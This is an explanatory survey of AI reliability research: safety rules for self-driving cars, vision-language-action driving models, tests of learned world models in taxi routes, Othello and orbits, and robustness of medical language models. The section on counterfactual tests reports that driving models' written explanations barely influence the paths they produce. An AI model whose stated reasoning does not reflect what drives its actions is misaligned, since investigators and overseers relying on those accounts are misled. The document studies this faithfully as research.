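Even a proven formula can omit a case. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) pointed out that the original formula compares only the cars' final positions. Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters per second, but the rear car can brake at 8 meters per second squared and the front car at 4. The rear car stops in a shorter distance, so the formula's result is negative and the minimum distance is set to zero. At that distance, the cars would collide during the rear car's response time. Koopman and colleagues added terms to cover this case. Hasuo's version excludes it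 by assuming that the front car can always brake harder than the rear car.

A rule for following another car also doesn't cover a stopped school bus. RSS includes the general principle that cars should be cautious where visibility is limited, which would apply to a child hidden in front of a bus. Someone still has to turn that principle into an exact condition and response. Hasuo acknowledges that the number of driving situations is huge and that each needs its own rule and proof. Engineers can use the rules they have while they write more, because the planner stays in control wherever no rule applies.

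### When perception supplies the wrong numbers

The formula protects the car only if the perception software correctly locates other vehicles and measures their speeds. If the software misses a vehicle, the system cannot check its distance from that vehicle.

Errors in speed can be harder to notice. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested a monitor that checks whether measured speeds are plausible. The monitor could catch brief errors above 2 meters per second, but it reliably caught lasting errors only above 6. If a car ahead is traveling at 24 meters per second but the software measures 30, a rear car traveling at 30 would keep a distance of 70 meters when it needs 90. In the worst case, if the rear car braked at only the 4 meters per second squared that the formula assumes, it would hit the front car at about 28 mph. If it braked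 at 8, it would stop in time, so cautious values in the formula can compensate for some perception errors.

The formula also requires a value for how slippery the road is. A model like the one in the umbrella example could supply this, but it would rate an icy street at four in the morning as safe. The formula would then allow a distance of 21 meters instead of 112. Always assuming ice would avoid this, but Koopman and colleagues argue that people would not want a car that drove so cautiously on dry roads. They suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own proven limits. The system would still have to recognize the context, because choosing the wrong category could make it unsafe.

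The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covered planning but not sensing errors, which they proposed to handle with at least two independent sensing systems. They claimed that testing these systems on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough. By the 3/*N* rule, 100,000 hours without a failure would show that one system fails less than about 3 times in 100,000 hours. Two independent systems would then both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. But if only one failure in 1,000 affected both systems, because of heavy rain or an unfamiliar object, they could fail together about 30 times as often.

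The rules can also account for uncertainty about perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS in which the software considers a set of possible scenes and chooses an action that is safe in all of them. If the true scene is in the set with 99.9 percent probability, the action is safe with at least that probability. This holds only if the 99.9 percent figure is accurate, and a network's probability estimates may be too high when a scene is unlike its training data.

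Supporters of RSS reply that it shows which perception errors matter. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), failing to recognize an object 50 meters off the road does not affect safety if the car would have driven the same way had it recognized the object. The paper also argues that if an object's label keeps changing, the car can plan for the worst reasonable behavior of anything the object might be. That could have helped in Tempe, but it would also make the car slow down for many harmless objects beside the road.

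### Cummings's objection to hybrids

A neuro-symbolic method combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or stored facts. In her 2021 article, Cummings argues that this combination "will not fundamentally solve the brittleness problem," because both parts are brittle. She says networks roughly reproduce bottom-up reasoning and written rules reproduce rule-following, but neither can handle great uncertainty or provide top-down reasoning. She thinks progress requires a different kind of computation, based on context and causes.

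*ROAD-R* gives some support to her view. Its labels include no animals, yet it requires every box to be labelled with a type of object and anything crossing to be labelled as a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a deer crossed the road, the correction program could not produce a correct description, however well the network detected the animal.

But a hybrid can avoid some of the faults of its parts. If written rules can only block a learned planner's choices, the car makes a dangerous move only when the planner proposes one and the rules miss it. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 dangerous moves, 400 of them because of perception errors that also mislead the rules, and the rules catch 95 percent of the other 600. The car then makes 430 dangerous moves. The reduction is 57 percent rather than 95 percent because both parts depend on the same perception, but it is still substantial. The rules might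 also make the car brake for objects that do not exist, so a full comparison would have to include those errors.

Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) in effect reply to Cummings in *Machine Learning with Requirements*. They argue that unintended behavior often breaks requirements that people knew before they collected any data, so developers should write these requirements down at the start and check both the data and the model against them. A system that controls a car will need such rules somewhere, so they see no good reason to ignore the rules while building its learned parts.

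Their medical example shows how accurate models can break a simple requirement. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. The researchers used records from UK Biobank, a large health study, to train separate models to predict the risk within one year, two years and so on up to ten. For over 99 percent of patients, the risk predicted by neural networks fell at least once as the period grew longer. With logistic regression, this happened for about 20 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the direct harm is probably limited.

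The reply refutes the claim that combining the methods cannot make a system safer, because developers can remove a known kind of contradiction without giving the system human-like understanding. However, the reply does not address Cummings's point about situations for which nobody has written a rule. Requirements that always hold are often too general to help in those situations. For example, the requirement that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once does not determine what a car should do when an officer waves it through a red light.

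### From camera images to a path

A language model trained on text and images may have learned about police officers and school buses without anyone writing rules for them. A vision-language-action model uses such a network to drive. It takes in images and text and produces an action, such as a path for the car.

Nvidia describes its version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model works roughly as follows:

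1. An encoder converts images from several cameras, taken at several moments, into numerical units called tokens. The model also receives the car's recent motion and, if available, instructions such as where to turn.
2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these tokens. Nvidia had trained it on 3.7 million questions about images and videos, including 24,700 videos chosen for driving.
3. The model writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering a crosswalk. Nvidia calls this a chain of causation.
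4. A separate network, the action expert, produces a path covering about the next six seconds, as a series of accelerations and curves.

The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a path, a method known as flow matching. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the formula for the mixture used in training:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

Here *ε* is random noise, *a* is the path the driver actually took, and *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the path. For a single acceleration, suppose the noise is 1 and the driver's value was −3, which means the driver braked. Halfway between them the value is −1, and the correct direction is −4. Adding half of −4 to −1 covers the remaining distance and gives −3.

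Nvidia combined automatic labeling with human work to create example explanations. It wanted to avoid vague advice such as "be cautious," irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and mentions of events that had not happened yet. After training the model to imitate these examples, Nvidia used reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs, to improve the model's explanations and make them agree with the paths.

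EMMA, a model that Waymo's researchers described in a 2024 paper, builds on Google's Gemini language model and writes its planned path as text. The researchers acknowledged that it could process only a few images at a time and did not use lidar or radar. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that writing a path as text is inefficient and ignores the physical limits on how a car can move, which is why Nvidia uses a separate action expert. EMMA is a research model, so its results are not evidence about the software in Waymo's robotaxis.

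### Nvidia's own results

Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a similar model that produces only paths. In simulations where the scene responded to the car's actions, the car left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. Nvidia also says that the model drove successfully on city streets and took 99 milliseconds to respond. The University of Leicester, however, says that Alpamayo's models are too demanding to run in a car for now. The two accounts may differ because a test car can carry more powerful computers.

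These figures come from Nvidia and measure improvement over its own baseline, not how safe the car is. They suggest that learning to explain decisions helps a model drive, but that could be because the explanations gave it better information during training. The explanations it writes on the road may not affect the path it takes.

Two of Nvidia's other figures are weaker evidence. Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the explanations by 45 percent, as graded by another AI model. Training had also used feedback from a model of that kind, so some improvement in the grades is to be expected. Agreement between explanations and paths rose by 37 percent, but they could agree because both depend on the same images, even if neither affects the other.

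### Changing the reasons while the scene stays the same

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to judge whether a model's stated reasons are faithful to its action. Researchers can observe whether the reasons match the action, or they can change the reasons and see whether the action changes too. Only the second method can show that the reasons affected the action.

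In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They work at KAIST, a South Korean university, and their test is independent of Nvidia. They edited the explanation a model had written, then had the model produce a new path from the same images. For instance, they replaced an explanation about stopping for a pedestrian in a crosswalk with a statement that the path ahead was clear. In other tests they swapped left and right, inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with dots, or deleted it.

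A path can shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning does not. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each explanation and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta = d_{\text{edited}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Each *d* is the distance between the new path and the path produced with the unedited explanation. Suppose reversing an explanation moves the path by 0.8 meters and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.5 meters. The change in meaning then accounts for the 0.3-meter difference. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 6 meters, the meaning of the explanation has 5 percent as much effect as the images.

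Those numbers are invented, but Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning had only a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and datasets. This is a demanding comparison, because a car that can see nothing is likely to change its path a great deal. The researchers also edited the images to remove objects given as reasons in the models' explanations, including 157 for Alpamayo-1.5, and checked whether the explanation and the path both changed. They concluded from all the tests that the stated reasons were only weakly connected to the driving.

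*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even stronger result for Alpamayo-1.5. For the same scene, the researchers gave the model contradictory explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or rapid acceleration. The model's paths were nearly identical whenever it had either the images or the car's recent motion, and the explanations had no measurable influence in any test. They had a small effect on another model, OpenREAD, but only when it had no images.

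The paper concludes that these models produce their reasoning alongside the path and not as a step towards it. That describes the effect fairly, but in Alpamayo's design the model writes the explanation first and then passes it to the action expert. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* explains that the action expert also has access to everything the language model has processed, including the images and the car's motion. It can therefore learn to ignore the explanation.

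Ordinary training gives a driving model little reason not to rely on the car's recent motion. In most recordings, a braking car keeps braking and a car going straight keeps going straight, so recent motion predicts the next few seconds well on average. But it fails as a guide when a child steps into the road. Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues, which similarly found that a model could still plan well without explanations or even images, but planned worse without the written information that normally accompanied them.

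### Whether the reasons should control the car

A car may sometimes be safer if it ignores its stated reasons. If someone changes the text to say that the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still stop. The tests of edited explanations therefore show that people should not treat an explanation as the cause of what the car did, but they do not show that these models drive badly. After a crash, investigators who relied on the text could correct the wrong fault. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, also warns that an explanation can sound coherent without having produced the decision.

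Developers could force the path to depend on the explanation. Alpamayo's action expert estimates the probability of a path given the images, the car's motion and the reasons:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{images},\ \text{motion},\ \text{reasons})$$

In the strictest design that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* considers, the images can affect the path only through the reasons:

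$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{reasons})$$

Changing a reason would then have to change the action. But a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" does not give the pedestrian's exact position or the curve of the lane. The reasons would have to include all the measurements needed for steering, and any mistake in them would affect the car directly. Writing long explanations can also be too slow for driving, as the survey notes. Some developers therefore keep the reasoning in the network's internal numbers, where people cannot read it.

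Another option is to use the explanation to check the path. If the text calls for stopping and the path continues ahead, the software could slow the car and record the disagreement. The text need not control the path, but it must be right in some of the cases where the path is wrong. Suppose a model produces 1 million paths, 100 of them dangerous, and the text correctly calls for a stop in 60 of the dangerous cases. If it also wrongly calls for a stop in 1 percent of the safe cases, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, or about 167 for every correct alarm. Developers would have to make the explanations much more accurate before a car could brake every time the two disagreed.

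These tests don't rule out that training on text and images improves driving in ways that never appear in the explanation. The action expert can use the language model's internal processing of a scene, which may contain a world model (a representation of how things in the world are arranged and change). To find out whether broad knowledge helps, researchers could train two driving models that differ only in whether they had the general training on text and images, then compare them in situations that appear in neither model's driving data.

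## What a model trained on taxi routes knows about the city

A network trained on text might build an internal model of the world the text describes, or it might only learn which words tend to follow which. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that text alone can never teach a system what words mean. Other researchers have since tested part of this dispute by training networks on sequences from small worlds whose rules are completely known, such as a street map or a board game, and checking how much of each world the network has recovered.

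### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a program trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation from its data, however much text it reads, because it never observes what speakers intend.

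In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can praise the idea without A noticing anything wrong, because B often praised A's ideas. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is.

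Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much more sensible advice. This is only limited evidence against the prediction that such a system must fail, because the internet contains plenty of advice about bears and developers no longer train chatbots on text prediction alone.

According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. By the time Bender and Koller's paper appeared, they had heard many objections and answered several.

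One objection to the octopus argument is that training data can include more than form. Bender and Koller, who proposed the argument, accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, for example, or from computer code with tests that give the correct output for each input. X-ray networks similarly learn from images paired with diagnoses, and driving models from camera images paired with the paths that drivers took. These systems may have other problems, but the octopus argument does not directly apply to them.

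Another objection is that a large enough amount of text would suffice. Bender and Koller reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the octopus could instead work out a compact model of the islands that fits the conversations and use it to answer messages it has never seen.

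Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They say that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, the result would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The second option makes their claim hard to test, because one could say the same about any task that a language model does well.

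### Four junctions on one street

A hypothetical two-way street has four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Every trip starts at junction 1 and consists of a list of moves, such as "east, east, west." A car can only go east at junction 1 and only west at junction 4, but it can go either way at junctions 2 and 3.

A trip can be any length, so there are infinitely many possible trips, but four positions and a rule for moving between them are enough to generate them all. The question is whether a network trained only on the lists will learn those positions.

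A common test checks whether the network's predicted next move is legal. A program with no map could pass every time by starting east and then always reversing its last move, since a car on a two-way street can always turn back. Its predictions would be the same however many junctions the street had.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised two tests that are harder to pass this way:

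- The compression test checks whether the model treats the same position alike, however the car got there. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at junction 2, so the same moves should be possible afterwards. The reversing program goes west after the first route and east after the second, so it fails.
- The distinction test checks whether the model tells different positions apart. "East" ends at junction 2 and "east, east" at junction 3. From junction 2 a car can go east twice more, but from junction 3 it can only do so once. The reversing program continues in exactly the same way from both, so it fails again.

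Looking one move ahead cannot distinguish junction 2 from junction 3, because the same two moves are legal at both. The difference appears only after two moves.

In general, let *L*(*q*) be the set of all legal continuations from position *q*, and let *Lᵐ*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after route *s*. The model has recovered the map if

$$L^m(s) = L(q) \quad \text{for every route } s \text{ that leads to } q$$

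To score the distinction test, the researchers take two positions, *q₁* and *q₂*, and a route to each, *s₁* and *s₂*. They list the sequences that are legal from *q₁* but become illegal from *q₂* at their last move. If *D* is that list, one of their measures is the share of it that the model gets right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\big|D \cap \big(L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2)\big)\big|}{|D|}$$

The expression in parentheses is the set of sequences that the model accepts after *s₁* but not after *s₂*. The only sequence of up to two moves that distinguishes junctions 2 and 3 is "east, east." The reversing program accepts it after neither route, so its recall is 0.

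Vafa and colleagues prove that a model must have recovered the map if it identifies exactly which next moves are legal after every possible route. But a model that is almost always right can have recovered very little of it. They describe a version of the game Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

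### Manhattan from lists of turns

The researchers then applied the tests to Manhattan. New York's taxi records give the start and end of each trip but not the route, so the researchers generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They made three training sets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks through the city.

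Each example contained the starting point, the destination and a list of compass directions, but no map or coordinates. The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They tested it on pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data.

The results looked excellent. Between 96 and 99 percent of the routes were legal, and 97 percent of those from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. The new tests gave a different picture (1 is a perfect score):

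| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn scores are rounded up, and none of the networks was perfect. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one turn ahead, the network trained on random walks scored 100 percent on compression as well. Its failures appeared only over longer sequences, as with junctions 2 and 3.

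In the compression test, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after another route to the same position. A single mismatch counted as a failure. If each continuation independently had a 2 percent chance of a mismatch, the network would fail 45 percent of the time, so a network that was almost always consistent could in principle score 0.50. But the scores did not depend much on how many continuations the researchers sampled, which suggests that where the network was inconsistent, mismatches were frequent.

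The distinction scores are less fair to the two networks trained on shortest routes. A planner with a perfect map that is driving to junction 4 would only continue east from junction 2 or 3, so it would reject "west, west" from both, although that route is legal from junction 3. The test would count this as a failure to tell the junctions apart. The compression scores do not have this problem, because a perfect planner would continue the same way from junction 2 however it had reached it.

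### Streets that cannot exist

To see what city the networks' directions implied, the researchers sampled 6,400 routes from each network and had a program draw the map. The program started with Manhattan's real intersections and added a false street only when no real street fit the directions. It chose the false street that made the largest number of later steps work.

The map from the network trained on random walks contained streets that were supposed to run northwest but headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the team inserted them into correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from the result. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

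The trips used to make these maps were harder than those in the original test. The researchers chose starting points and destinations at random, which made the trips less like the training data, and 20 percent of this network's routes were illegal. The maps therefore show how the networks behave on unfamiliar trips and exaggerate how often they make errors on ordinary ones.

### One wrong turn

A driver who meets a closed road has to find another way. To imitate this, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always making sure that the destination was still reachable. The table gives the percentage of routes that were legal from start to finish:

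| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The size of the training set implies that an average shortest route has about 38 turns. If 1 percent of turns are detours, about 32 percent of such routes will include at least one. The network failed on 31 percent of its routes, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the trips that included one.

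This is a case of distribution shift. The network was trained only on efficient routes, and a detour put it partway through a route that no efficient driver would take.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a faulty internal map makes a network fragile. Their results for random walks only partly support this. The network trained on random walks produced the impossible streets and failed half of the compression tests, yet it completed 97 percent of its routes when half of its turns were replaced, because its training data already included wandering routes. The variety of the training routes seems to predict success with detours at least as well as the coherence of the map.

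Ordinary navigation software already stores a map of Manhattan and searches it, so nobody needs a network to work out the streets. The experiment matters for fields that have no such map, where people hope a network has found one. The team also tested eight general language models, now several generations old, on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it treated them alike only 21 percent of the time.

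### A game board inside a network

The best-known evidence that a network can build an internal model comes from Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the color of discs all over the board.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in a game from the list of earlier moves. The network wasn't told the rules or even that there was a board, and it saw each move only as one of 60 symbols. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which studied the same network, points out that the training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves, so the network was learning which moves are allowed, not how to win.

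Researchers look for a game board inside the network with a probe, a small separate program that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on games it was not trained on, those numbers contain the information, but the network might not use it. In the taxi study, a probe could identify the car's current intersection from the trained networks' internal numbers more than 90 percent of the time, even though those networks often treated the same intersection differently depending on the route.

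Researchers therefore also change the internal numbers and see what happens. In the simplest version, they take the numbers *x* at some point in the network and add a multiple of the direction *v* that the probe associates with, say, a black disc on a particular square:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The list of moves stays the same, so a network that relied only on patterns in the list should not change its predictions in any particular way. A network that uses the board should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on that square. The Othello network's predictions did change to fit the altered board. This is the same kind of test as editing a driving model's written explanation and checking whether the path changes, except that here the edit changed the output.

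*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other language models with new probing methods and found further evidence that they learn the board.

Vafa and colleagues' own results on Othello are at least as important, because their tests don't involve looking inside the network. They compared a network trained on random games with one trained on championship games, and the two performed about equally well on the older tests. On the compression test, however, the first scored 0.98 and the second 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of each network's moves with random legal ones, the first still produced legal games 97 percent of the time and the second 5 percent.

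This is probably because strong players keep to sensible positions, where a rough rule about which moves usually come next is good enough. Random games lead to many odd positions where only the actual rules work.

Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the network has recovered the structure of the game without connecting any symbol to a real disc. Their definition of meaning requires that connection. For safety, the structure usually matters more. A route planner has to represent which streets connect, and it can do that without representing what a street is.

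### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be long before Isaac Newton explained why they moved as they did. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper led by Vafa, asks whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's explanation.

Its method, the inductive bias probe, is to give a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examine how it fills in the rest. Many different rules will fit a few examples, so the rule the network uses indicates what it learned before. Here the network had been trained to predict the paths of planets, and the new task was to predict the forces on them. Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from its star cuts the force on it to a quarter. A network that had learned this law from the orbits should correctly predict the other forces from a few known ones.

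The networks predicted orbits well but did not extrapolate the forces as Newton's law requires. The test is demanding because the original training did not reward the networks for representing forces, and an engineer who only wanted to predict orbits would not care about the failure. But the paper also found that models that do better on these probes also do better at new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules, so the result matters to anyone who plans to reuse a model for a different purpose.

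The researchers also tried to find out what the networks had learned instead. For Othello and for a simple lattice, the networks tended to group positions by which next moves were legal. On the four-junction street, that would mean treating junctions 2 and 3 as the same place. This is a natural result of training a network to predict the next move, because the two junctions hardly differ for that purpose.

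This finding is consistent with the nearly perfect compression and distinction scores on Othello, because the tests measure different things. A network may distinguish two boards when it predicts moves, yet treat them as similar when it has to learn something new from a few examples.

### Games without instructions

The taxi, Othello and orbit networks each learned from one kind of sequence. Large general models have much broader training and can also build a model of an unfamiliar situation while dealing with it.

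ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games designed to test this. Chollet (2026) writes that the player gets no instructions and has to find out how the game works and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and factual knowledge, so training on internet text helps little. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

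By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 percent on a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. On that setup, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, so it is unlikely to have been simply trying everything.

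The gap between the two scores is a reason to be careful about what a low score means. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. Some of the low scores therefore reflected lost memory, not an inability to work out the rules. But memory settings cannot explain the rise on the standard setup from less than 1 percent to 62.7 percent.

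Astra's notes also give a rare view of what it had worked out. They recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the planned moves in a compact notation that Astra had made up for the game. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, Astra faced a maze full of guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Other developers have built this approach into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that can write its model of a game as a program and test it for errors before planning with it. Its developers report a score of 100 percent on the public games, but anyone can study those games in advance.

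These results are strong evidence that a current system can form an accurate model of a small, unfamiliar world and act on it. They are weaker evidence on whether text alone is enough, since companies also train such systems on images and reward them for correct solutions. They also don't show that a robotaxi or a hospital model would do the same. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player can also learn by trying things and failing, which is not acceptable with patients or pedestrians.

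### Testing without the true map

The Othello results do not fit the strong claim that minimizing prediction error can never produce context or meaning. A network trained only on lists of moves learned the game's rules almost completely, and changing its internal representation of the board changed its predictions. Someone can still defend the claim by saying that meaning requires contact with real objects, but then the claim no longer implies that the system will make mistakes.

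The taxi results support the weak claim. The network trained on shortest routes made almost no illegal turns, usually found the best route, and contained a readable record of its location. A developer could easily have taken these results as proof that the network had a sound map of the city, but closing a few roads would have shown that it didn't. Passing medical exams, likewise, doesn't prove that a language model has a sound understanding of medicine.

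Vafa and colleagues could run their tests because they had the true map of Manhattan. No hospital has a complete list of the states a patient can be in, with the correct treatment for each, but parts of both tests are possible without one. A model should give the same advice when the facts about a patient are put in a different order, and different advice when one decisive fact changes, such as an allergy to the proposed drug. A doctor can write pairs of patient descriptions by hand to check this, and a failure reveals a fault even if nobody knows how the model represents the patient internally.

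## Medical language models when the question or the user changes

Large language models now pass medical licensing examinations with near-perfect scores. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered between 95.6 and 97.2 percent of 793 questions from Japan's national examination. But someone who falls ill at home describes the problem differently from an examiner, and may leave out the most important fact. Models often do much worse when researchers alter the questions or let ordinary people ask them. The size of the drop depends on the model and on how the researchers score its answers.

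### What an examination question supplies

The most common test is MedQA, a collection of 12,723 questions from medical licensing examinations. Each question describes a patient and offers four answers, one of which is correct. The question writer has already chosen which findings to mention, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to gather them and decide without a list that includes the right answer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) uses MedQA to compare models, but cautions that it is not a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

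*Green Shielding* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA without the answer options. The model got 59.9 percent right, and 19.3 percent on a harder collection. It is a small model, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best models would perform. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a score on fixed questions does not show whether a model would give the same recommendation if someone added an irrelevant detail.

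A model that scores 97 percent has most of the textbook facts in some usable form, but it is still uncertain whether it can apply them when a description is incomplete or unfamiliar.

### Taking away the familiar answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers." After a clinician checked whether this was the right choice, 68 questions remained.

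In the published example, the original answer was "Reassurance," meaning that the patient needs no treatment. A similar invented question might describe a healthy three-day-old baby with a blotchy rash that is harmless and fades by itself, and offer the options of an antibiotic cream, an antiviral drug, a skin biopsy and reassurance. The altered version replaces reassurance with "None of the other answers" and changes nothing else. A model that recognizes the rash can still reject the cream, the drug and the biopsy, but one that has mainly learned to pair such descriptions with the word "reassurance" won't find that word among the options and may choose the cream.

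All six models did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Correct on original (of 68) | Correct on altered (of 68) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These rows follow the order of the models in the paper's table. The paper's text matches the middle drops to the models differently, with 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o.

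Bedi and colleagues read the drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but the test does not rule out other explanations. Rejecting three options is harder than recognizing one, and a model trained to pick the best available option may choose a mediocre treatment instead of rejecting them all. Doctors might also score lower on the altered questions, but the study did not test any doctors. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that work through a problem at length before answering, had the smallest drops, so the drop is not a fixed property of language models.

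All six models date from early 2025 or before. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes related tests of GPT-5 on questions with medical images. When the researchers substituted a different image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. On questions that require the image, it scored 66.3 percent with the image and 37.7 percent without it. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without the images because it often refused to answer. A doctor should also refuse when the scan is missing, so the model with the lower score behaved more safely here.

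### Chatbots in the hands of 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. All three agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and history, so participants had to decide what to mention.

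The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering), or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions they based it on.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

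| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Chatbot users identified the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3 percent on that question, so their own errors about urgency were also a limitation.

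### Where the information was lost

Averaged over the three models, the success rate fell from 95 to 69 percent when a person had to describe the scenario. It then fell at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the person's final answer.

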